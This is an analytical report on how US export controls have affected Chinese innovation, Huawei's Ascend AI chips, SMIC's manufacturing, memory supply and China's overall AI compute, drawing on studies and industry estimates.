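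Another weakness of the supplier result is that records of who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so the researchers had to assume that the suppliers of 2014 had been suppliers all along. A company that won customers by inventing a good replacement in 2009 would look like an existing supplier that did more research because of the rule. It is believable that the rule increased suppliers' research, but the estimate of 361 per cent is probably too high.

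### Companies on the Entity List

Most other studies examine the Entity List, which names individual companies. Their results are much less favourable to the idea that controls stimulate innovation.

In *Technological Decoupling?* (2025), Cao, de Nicola and colleagues at the World Bank found 182 of the listed Chinese companies in a worldwide patent database. They compared those added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9 per cent. Weighted by how often later patents cited them, applications fell by 14.0 per cent, so the loss was greater among the companies' better inventions.

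The loss of American partners explains most of the fall in patents among Chinese companies on the Entity List. Between 2002 and 2012, American collaborators contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained through the American, European and international systems. After a company was added to the list, its work with American inventors declined, and the fall in patents was concentrated among companies that had previously had American partners. Listed companies that had never worked with Americans patented more than before. The fall was also smaller for listed companies with the most good patents in their industry.

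Cao and colleagues looked beyond listed companies, using citations to work out which fields of technology supply ideas to which others. Chinese patenting fell in fields that draw on the sanctioned ones (downstream fields) and rose modestly in fields that the sanctioned ones draw on (upstream fields). Han and colleagues studied listed companies, using a similar map of the links between fields, and found the same asymmetry. Companies in sanctioned and downstream fields performed worse after the sanctions, while companies upstream became more productive and produced more high-quality inventions. Chinese companies in the sanctioned fields also became more connected to American technology, Han and colleagues note, though Washington did not intend this.

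*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) examined spending instead of patents. It compared manufacturing and information technology companies that the United States added to its Entity List from 2018 onwards with similar unlisted companies, using 2015 to 2022 data from the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. The listed companies' R&D spending did not change significantly. Their government subsidies rose by about 23 per cent, mainly for companies whose American suppliers faced a presumption of denial. Companies under the milder case-by-case policy built up their inventories.

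Several earlier studies reported that listed companies became more innovative, but Hayakawa and Yang think that one common measure, R&D spending divided by total assets, may have been misleading. In their matched sample, the assets of listed companies fell by about 6 per cent. If a company keeps spending 6 on research while its assets fall from 100 to 94, the ratio rises from 6 to 6.4 per cent. However, the fall in assets did not hold up in one of their own checks, and some of the earlier studies also found an increase in patents, which a smaller denominator cannot explain.

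*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports the largest losses. The researchers work for MITRE, an organisation that does research for the US government. They had enough financial data to study 149 of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the Entity List. On average over the five years after listing, revenue was 58 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33 per cent lower and total assets 36 per cent lower. Measures of the companies' ability to pay their debts hardly changed. The researchers conclude that listing shrinks companies without generally bankrupting them, but they included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, so any that went out of business sooner are missing.

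Albertson and colleagues did not measure innovation. A company that loses half its revenue has less to spend on research unless the state makes up the difference, and Hayakawa and Yang's subsidy figures suggest that it does, at least roughly.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | American restriction | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Licence rule for certain goods, 2007 | 10,382 importers and 1,998 suppliers, 2000–2013 | More R&D and patents, especially related patents among suppliers |
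| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, additions of 2013–2019 | 182 companies identified, patents from 2006 | Fewer patents and lower quality; modest gains upstream |
| Han and colleagues | Entity List, by field of technology | Chinese companies on the stock market | Losses for targets and downstream; gains upstream |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, additions of 2018–2022 | Stock-market companies, 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D; more subsidies |
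| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 companies, 2012–2024 | Large falls in revenue, employment and assets |

Differences in what each company lost explain much of the disagreement. Under the 2007 rule, an importer lost certain goods but kept its other American suppliers, its research partners and its customers, so it still had most of what it needed to solve the problem. A company on the Entity List typically needs a licence for everything that American export law covers, and its partners and customers may leave because the listing makes it look risky. Cao and colleagues' finding about collaborators directly supports this explanation, because listed companies with no American partners to lose behaved more like the importers of 2007.

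The effect on innovation also depends on position in the supply chain. Liu and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Han and colleagues all find more innovation among suppliers of whatever the restrictions made scarce. Their agreement is more convincing because they define the supply relationship differently. Liu and colleagues follow sales of goods, while the others follow citations between patents. When a factory can no longer buy an American machine, it loses equipment, but a Chinese toolmaker gains a customer.

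Counting patents can give a different answer from measuring their quality or the profit they bring. In an earlier version of their work, Han and colleagues estimated that an increase in separation from American technology as large as the change between 2000 and 2019 was associated with 12.4 per cent more Chinese patents a year later, but also with 2.3 per cent lower productivity over two to three years. They call this reinventing the wheel. A company that has to develop its own version of something it used to buy will have new patents, but it may be no better off.

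The studies also cover different periods, which affects how well their methods work. All of them except Albertson and colleagues' compare innovation at affected companies with innovation at less affected ones. That works only if the comparison companies carry on as usual. In 2007 they probably did. After 2018, many unlisted companies feared that they would be next, and YMTC had hundreds of people replacing American technology three years before it was added to the Entity List. A study that used YMTC in 2019 as a comparison company would subtract some of the effect it was trying to measure. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge that the trade war may have pushed both groups in the same direction. Studies of the Entity List can therefore show that listing harms the listed company, but they may miss a rise in research across the whole industry.

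Hayakawa and Yang found a 6 per cent fall in assets, far smaller than the 36 per cent found by Albertson and colleagues, because they measured only the first year. Albertson and colleagues averaged over five years, during which the losses grew. Hayakawa and Yang also counted every stock-market company in a listed group as sanctioned. This would dilute the effect, because the licence requirement does not automatically extend to affiliates.

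### From ordinary companies to advanced chips

The controls on AI chips combine both kinds of restriction. They limit certain goods for all of China, as the 2007 rule did, and they also name Huawei, SMIC and YMTC on the Entity List. SMIC is affected both as a supplier to Huawei, which brought it orders after losing access to TSMC, and as a company on the Entity List that cannot buy the best machines. The studies imply that its motives became stronger and its means weaker, but we can't tell from them which effect was larger.

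Another reason for caution is that the average company in Albertson and colleagues' sample was much smaller than Huawei, with revenue of about 700 million yuan and about 640 employees before it was listed. Huawei spent 131.6 billion yuan on R&D in 2019 alone, and Beijing treats its survival as a national priority. In figures that Hayakawa and Yang reproduce, Huawei's R&D spending grew by about 19 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018 and about 12 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022. The controls may have redirected that money towards chips, and Huawei kept spending while its sales suffered, but the totals show no acceleration after 2019.

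Patents are also a poor guide to whether a factory can make an advanced chip in volume, because a patent application records an idea that may never be put into production. The importers of 2007 needed replacements for goods that already existed, many of which Chinese engineers were well able to make, whereas SMIC's difficulty is getting enough working chips from each wafer without EUV machines. The rise in the domestic share of tools is similarly limited as evidence, because most of those tools serve older processes.

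The controls very probably sped up Chinese production of equipment and materials for older nodes. The studies of suppliers, YMTC's behaviour and recent market shares all support this, and Beijing's long record of missed targets makes it hard to believe that subsidies alone would have achieved the same so soon. The case is weaker for advanced AI chips. Huawei had been designing its own chips for years, and SMIC was already making a simple 7-nanometre chip in 2021, before the October 2022 rules but after the restrictions on both companies. The clearest effect of the controls was to give the two companies customers. China would almost certainly have had a domestic AI chip by now without the controls, but companies like Alibaba and Tencent would have had little reason to buy it while they could still order from Nvidia.

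## How good Huawei's and SMIC's chips are, and how many they can make

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the Nvidia H100 of 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends of all types this year, a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with about a twenty-fifth of the total compute. SMIC could make enough logic dies for several times as many Ascends, but Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which used to come from South Korea.

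### Printing 7-nanometre features with DUV light

The light and the lens in a lithography machine limit how fine a line it can print:

finest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is about 0.28 in a well-run factory. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their finest line is about 40 nanometres wide. An EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but it uses light of 13.5 nanometres, so the same formula gives a finest line of about 11 nanometres. The finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are about 20 nanometres wide, with gaps of 20 nanometres between them. An EUV machine can print them in a single exposure, but a DUV machine cannot.

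SMIC therefore prints such a layer in parts. It exposes every second wire and etches those wires into a temporary mask. Then it puts a fresh light-sensitive coating on the wafer, shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres, and exposes and etches the wires in between. Finally, it etches the combined pattern into the chip. The most closely packed features need more rounds.

The second pattern has to land exactly between the lines of the first. If it is four nanometres off, one gap shrinks from 20 nanometres to 16 and the next grows to 24, and wires that are too close can interfere with each other or touch. Each extra round also takes up time on the lithography, coating, etching and cleaning machines, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. Each round can spoil chips too. If each round ruined half a per cent of the chips, thirty extra rounds would ruin about 14 per cent of them.

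The method works. TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips without EUV by 2018, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, although EUV makes production faster, more reliable and easier to scale up. SMIC also doesn't need the newest DUV machines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that an older ASML model, the NXT:1980, can make 7-nanometre-class chips if the chipmaker accepts slower production and lower yield. China could still import that model in 2025.

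### SMIC's progress since 2021

SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips, made on a process it calls N+1, were for mining cryptocurrency. It was selling them by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. Mining chips were a good first product because they contain little of the dense memory circuitry that makes phone processors hard to manufacture. SMIC used the next version of the process, N+2, to make the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which launched on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China.

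The phone embarrassed the US government, because the October 2022 rules were supposed to push Chinese factories back to processes older than 14 nanometres. But SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, and it had been able to buy most of the machines legally. Its Entity List entry of December 2020 ruled out only equipment "uniquely required" for 10 nanometres and below. Hardly any equipment except EUV machines fits that description, since factories use mostly the same tools for 14-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers.

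Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers together could make less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment in a 7-nanometre factory. The Mate 60 Pro was therefore good evidence of SMIC's skill with foreign machines, but much weaker evidence of self-sufficiency.

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin GPUs, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense for the rest of the decade. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20 per cent denser than N+3, while TSMC plans a 1.6-nanometre-class process by 2028. SMIC could make denser chips with DUV by splitting each layer into more exposures, but production would be slower and yields lower.

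### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

A simple formula shows why large dies are a problem for SMIC:

yield = exp(−defect density × area)

It gives the chance that a die has no defects, assuming defects land at random and a single one ruins the die.

Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, dies of that size have 1.33 defects on average, and about 26 per cent have none. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the same defect density, each die has 0.8 defects on average, and about 45 per cent have none.

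Smaller dies also fit more times on the wafer. Ignoring waste at the edge, a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 106 of the large dies or 177 of the small ones. After defects, that leaves 28 good large dies, enough for 14 chips, or 79 good small ones, enough for 39. The smaller chips contain less silicon, but the wafer still provides 70 per cent more working silicon in total. The advantage depends heavily on how clean the process is:

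| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 665 mm² die | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Working silicon per wafer, small dies relative to large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 67% | 1.3 times |
| 0.2 | 26% | 45% | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 4% | 14% | 3.8 times |

SMIC keeps its defect density secret. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for one of Huawei's phone processors, which has a die of 137 square millimetres. That yield would mean about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Real yields can be better than the formula predicts, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

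Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. TSMC reportedly made many of the dies in the 910C on a mature process, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) similarly says that smaller dies and advanced packaging would let Chinese designers get reasonable yields and large volumes.

Huawei gave up some speed in return, since the 950 has about 40 per cent less logic silicon than the 910C. Epoch AI's totals for 2026 imply that a 950 is equivalent to about 0.5 H100s and the older 910C to about 0.8. The 950 partly makes up for this by working natively with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which many models can now use without losing much accuracy.

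SMIC's factories do not currently limit Huawei's AI chip output, even with poor yields. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which require 2.14 million dies. At 79 good dies per wafer, that takes about 2,250 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. Even at the highest defect density in the table, the dies would use only about an eighth of that capacity, although phone processors and other companies' AI chips need some of it too.

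### The foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

A teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020, but in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through an intermediary, violating the export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies this way.

Most of the memory arrived legally. The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of that month, and Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in between. Patel and colleagues count 13 million foreign stacks in total, including earlier purchases and stacks from other suppliers. A 910C needs eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

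Huawei used much of its stock of foreign parts in 2025. Patel and colleagues forecast that it would produce 805,000 Ascends that year, up from 507,000 in 2024, including 653,000 910Cs. That forecast was very accurate if the market research firm IDC is right. 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* reports IDC's count of about four million accelerators shipped in China in 2025, of which Huawei supplied 812,000 and Nvidia 2.2 million. Huawei's record year therefore showed that it could design chips and that customers wanted them, but it relied on foreign parts that Huawei could not easily buy again.

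China's negotiators seem to have known that HBM was the weakness. In trade talks in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, they asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### Estimates for 2026

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips it could make with that memory.

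| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Korean HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by The Wall Street Journal. At theoretical peak speed, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei produces just under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure is at most 6 per cent.

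Some of the inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The figure of 750,000 units for the 950PR comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. But even if Huawei made twice as many of every chip, it would still produce less than 8 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

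The estimate also leaves out other Chinese designers. Huawei made about half of the 1.65 million Chinese accelerators in IDC's count for 2025, but Epoch AI credits it with about 80 per cent of the compute. On Epoch AI's figure, all Chinese companies together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

### How SemiAnalysis's forecast turned out

Patel and his co-authors at the research firm SemiAnalysis had expected a much worse year. In September 2025 they wrote that CXMT would make about two million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. They predicted that unless more foreign memory arrived, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 and could not reach a million.

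If Epoch AI's estimate is right, production instead almost doubled. The Korean stockpile lasted into 2026, whereas Patel and colleagues had expected a shortage by the end of 2025. Huawei also designed a chip that does not need HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

Huawei found a use for the slower memory by using different chips for the two stages of running a model. In the first stage, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. This takes a lot of arithmetic for every byte read from memory, so slow memory doesn't delay it much. In the second stage, called decode, the chip writes the answer piece by piece and reads the model's weights again for every piece. The 950PR handles prefill with memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, half the bandwidth of the 910C. The 950DT handles decode with the scarce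 HBM, which delivers 4 terabytes per second.

The forecast was more accurate about HBM itself. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's total is 750,000 chips, slightly fewer than Huawei made in 2025, and two-thirds of those contain foreign memory. The other 240,000, which use Chinese HBM, are close to what SemiAnalysis expected. The two estimates are not fully independent, though, because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's factories from SemiAnalysis.

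Patel and colleagues also estimated that SMIC's dies would have been enough for more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. Without controls, Huawei would probably have made fewer than that, since it would have had to compete with Nvidia for HBM, which was scarce everywhere. But even a fraction of that number would be a large loss. The estimate supports Chris McGuire's argument that captive customers are of little use to a manufacturer that cannot fill their orders. The controls on memory have limited Huawei's production, while the controls on finished chips have increased its sales.

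### Chinese memory through 2030

In September 2025 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced that the company's upcoming Ascend chips would all use HBM of its own design (Fortune, 2025), but Huawei has given few details about how that memory will be manufactured. Epoch AI suspects that the memory in the Ascend 950PR is not HBM in the usual sense, because it sits too far from the logic dies in a picture said to show the chip.

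The manufacturing depends mainly on CXMT, which is good at ordinary memory but started making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) late. According to SemiAnalysis, it was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, because Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese designers want some too.

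If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, it would produce about half a per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1 per cent in 2028, when Huawei's output would be roughly a million H100-equivalents. The 2026 figure would be four times as high without the five-month delay and Epoch AI's assumption that CXMT reaches SemiAnalysis's production rates only at the end of each year. Still, even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei throughout.

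Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable memory each company has and the amount of compute it attaches to each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei. By 2028 CXMT's expansion cuts that ratio to 11, but the gap in total computing power only halves because Nvidia's chips will have improved faster than Huawei's. Huawei's weaker chips would then account for almost as much of the gap as its shortage of memory. Epoch AI also considers an implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. This would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

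These comparisons use arithmetic speed, which is Huawei's weak point. Memory bandwidth is the fairer measure when AI models write long answers, and by that measure Huawei's output using Chinese HBM grows from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

Epoch AI offers only a rough scenario for 2030. It assumes that China's memory makers will process two million wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also guesses the speed and memory of the Ascend 980, because Huawei has not specified them. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

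In the same scenario, Huawei would produce 14 to 20 times as much compute as it does in 2026, and half to three-quarters as much as Nvidia is producing this year. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but China would no longer be short of compute by 2026 standards.

### The September 2026 roadmap

Huawei brought forward the deadlines for its Ascend 960 chips in September 2026. Its roadmap from the previous year had scheduled them for the last quarter of 2027, and Huawei (2026) still gave that date in its April slides. At the company's annual conference in Shanghai, Wang Tao, a rotating chairman, said the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to Huawei's press text in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Huawei promises to double computing power with each generation.

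| Chip | Ships from | Speed with 4-bit numbers (quadrillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 4 | — |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | 8 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 35 | 22 |

Before the new dates came out, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from about 7 to 1 in 2026 to 17.5 to 1 in 2027, the ratio between Rubin and the 950. If the 960DT arrives on time, the ratio for most of 2027 will be about 9 to 1. The announced specifications for a large Ascend 960 system are 4,096 chips and a combined speed of eight quintillion 8-bit operations per second, so each chip would be almost exactly as fast as an H100. Huawei would then match the H100 more than four years after Nvidia began shipping it.

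Releasing the 960 earlier doesn't necessarily give Huawei more compute. The same system has about one petabyte of HBM, or 250 gigabytes per chip. The 960 is twice as fast as the 950DT but has nearly twice the memory of the larger 950DT, which has 144 gigabytes. As long as HBM limits production, Huawei would get only slightly more compute from its supply by switching to the 960. Since most of the improvement cannot come from denser transistors, Huawei also has to fit more or larger dies into each package, which creates more chances for something to go wrong.

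Huawei has admitted that it cannot meet demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, who also warns that some of the announced numbers still lack a datasheet. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and blamed a tight supply of components, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei will make only about 320,000 in 2026.

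Huawei could charge more because its customers had few alternatives. Eric Xu said in September 2026, relying on Huawei's own data, that Ascends were now outselling Nvidia's chips in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). The price increase also weakens the argument that Ascends are slow but cheap. Epoch AI assumed prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, at which the two offered equal memory bandwidth per dollar. If $20,000 was the old price, the new one is $32,000, and the B300 provides 60 per cent more bandwidth per dollar.

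### Larger clusters and better software

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 GPUs over Nvidia's fastest links. Huawei calls such a system a supernode because it is meant to work as a single computer. The company has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with the 910C, as TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported. 董's *华为全联接大会* gives that figure for supernodes with the newer 950 instead, but Huawei's own text supports TechNode's version.

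Inside an Nvidia rack, all 72 GPUs can simultaneously send data to one another at full speed. Huawei achieved this with 384 chips, but doing it with thousands is harder. Its design for 8,192 Ascend 950s sends traffic between distant chips over shared links, which can get congested. Epoch AI cannot judge how well the design works, because Huawei has not published the relevant measurements. The system Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, and the Ascend 960 version will have 4,096 instead of the 15,488 originally planned.

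Large supernodes should suit models that consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. The developer can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip has less to store and compute. In a simulation of training on 100,000 chips, Huawei's laboratory found that supernodes of about 4,000 chips used 2.75 times as much of the chips' capacity as ordinary eight-chip servers did. Huawei was simulating its own product, and the result is not a comparison with Nvidia's racks.

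Networking chips together doesn't increase the supply. Huawei says its network can link up to a million Ascend chips, but a cluster of that size would use two-thirds of the chips Epoch AI estimates are produced in a year.

Software is the other way to get more from the same hardware, and it can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per GPU with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, dates from 2018, and Epoch AI judges that it is still years behind. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

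Huawei is counting on its captive customers to improve CANN by finding its faults, as Nvidia's customers did for CUDA, and what they learn can shape the next chip. There are signs of progress. Huawei has opened much of CANN's code to outsiders, who now make up 61 per cent of its developers. It says companies have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascends, but doesn't say how large those models are. The 950 also supports CUDA's style of programming, which should make it easier to move programs over from Nvidia's chips. Huawei considered this important enough to give it space on a die it was otherwise trying to shrink.

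Huawei can probably catch up fastest in software, because it requires neither EUV machines nor Korean memory. But improving CANN can only bring Ascend chips closer to their peak speed, and the 950's peak speed is half that of an H100.

### Stacking logic with LogicFolding

Huawei's plan for the 2030s is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. A factory makes two dies on an ordinary 5- to 7-nanometre-class process, places one on top of the other and joins them with dense copper contacts. This fits nearly twice as many transistors over the same area without making them smaller. Some signals also travel a shorter distance, because they can cross between layers instead of running the length of the die.

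The first product is a phone processor for Huawei's Mate 90. Huawei reports that it has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41 per cent less power and runs at a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the power and speed figures come from different settings, so the phone can't have both benefits at once.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger. If 70 per cent of the small phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two working dies. With the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and little more than 1 per cent of stacks. A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and stacking only the good ones, but LogicFolding seems to depend mostly on machines that join whole wafers, so bad dies can't be left out. Heat is also harder to remove from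 AI chips, because an AI accelerator uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and the heat from one layer of a stack has to pass through the other.

Huawei therefore plans to practise on phone chips for several years. The first folded Ascend, the 990, is due in 2030, and the company hopes to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028, on TSMC's much denser 1.6-nanometre-class process.

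The export controls hardly restrict LogicFolding, which gives it an advantage over Huawei's other options. China can still buy most of the machines for bonding, aligning and polishing the layers. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way. At the Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one kind of bonding machine, China's share of sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Those machines have other uses, so the increase is only weak evidence that Chinese factories are preparing to stack logic in volume.

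### Chinese lithography machines

A Chinese EUV machine would let SMIC print denser transistors with fewer exposures. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype of one component, a light source with an output of 15 watts. The company claims that 90 per cent of the prototype's parts are Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, says mass production is three to five years away and that the main obstacles are power and long-term stability.

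A 15-watt source is much weaker than the sources of about 250 watts in ASML's first EUV machines for volume production. A wafer needs a certain amount of light, so each exposure would take about 17 times as long at 15 watts. A complete machine also needs a mechanism that positions the wafer to within about a nanometre, and nearly perfect mirrors, because lenses absorb EUV light.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that South Korean specialists doubt China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China's announcement of progress may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. The specialists' technical doubts are well founded, though they may be biased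 because South Korea's chipmakers compete with China's. Epoch AI similarly expects no usable Chinese EUV machine before 2030.

China has made more progress with DUV. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026, and that they were moving towards limited commercial use. That is about a year later than the Made in China 2025 roadmap required. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) suggests the machines could start a second supply chain for chips. Ahn is more cautious, because China announced another DUV machine a few years ago and he has not yet heard of a factory using it in mass production.

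Chinese DUV machines would make SMIC's existing processes harder to stop, but they would not make its chips denser, since SMIC already has better machines from ASML. The United States and the Netherlands can still slow SMIC's expansion by refusing to sell or service DUV machines. They will lose that option if the Chinese machines prove accurate enough to print a 7-nanometre layer in several exposures.

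## Whether the shortage of chips has slowed Chinese AI

By most measures, the best Chinese AI models of mid-2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones, although China had only about a seventh of the world's AI compute. Chinese developers complain that they have too few chips, and at least one has had to stop taking new customers. It is harder to tell whether the gap in quality would be smaller without the export controls, because smuggled chips, rented foreign chips and lessons from American models make up for part of the shortage.

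### China's stock of compute

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
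| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China's share was about 14 per cent.

The figure for Chinese-made chips overstates what Chinese factories can do alone. More than half of it is Huawei's Ascend 910C, which relied heavily on foreign dies and memory. The figure for lawful imports is too low. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

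In a second article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve its users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two analysts compared notes only after they had finished, but both relied on many guesses, so the close match may be partly luck.

Another rough check comes from a speech on a Chinese government website, which a reader of the first article pointed out. The speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but only half as many if it is for 8-bit. The 16-bit reading is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

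Smuggled and remotely used chips probably made up almost half of China's AI compute by November 2026, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026). Zakaria's earlier count put their share at 52 per cent. Growing domestic production could explain a small decline. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will add about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026.

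Legal imports have added very little. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China after Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had calculated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that the new rule could permit up to a million. Beijing's own restrictions account for much of the difference.

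### How many chips get around the controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute inside the country. xAI, a leading American AI company, had roughly as much compute as the smuggled total at the time.

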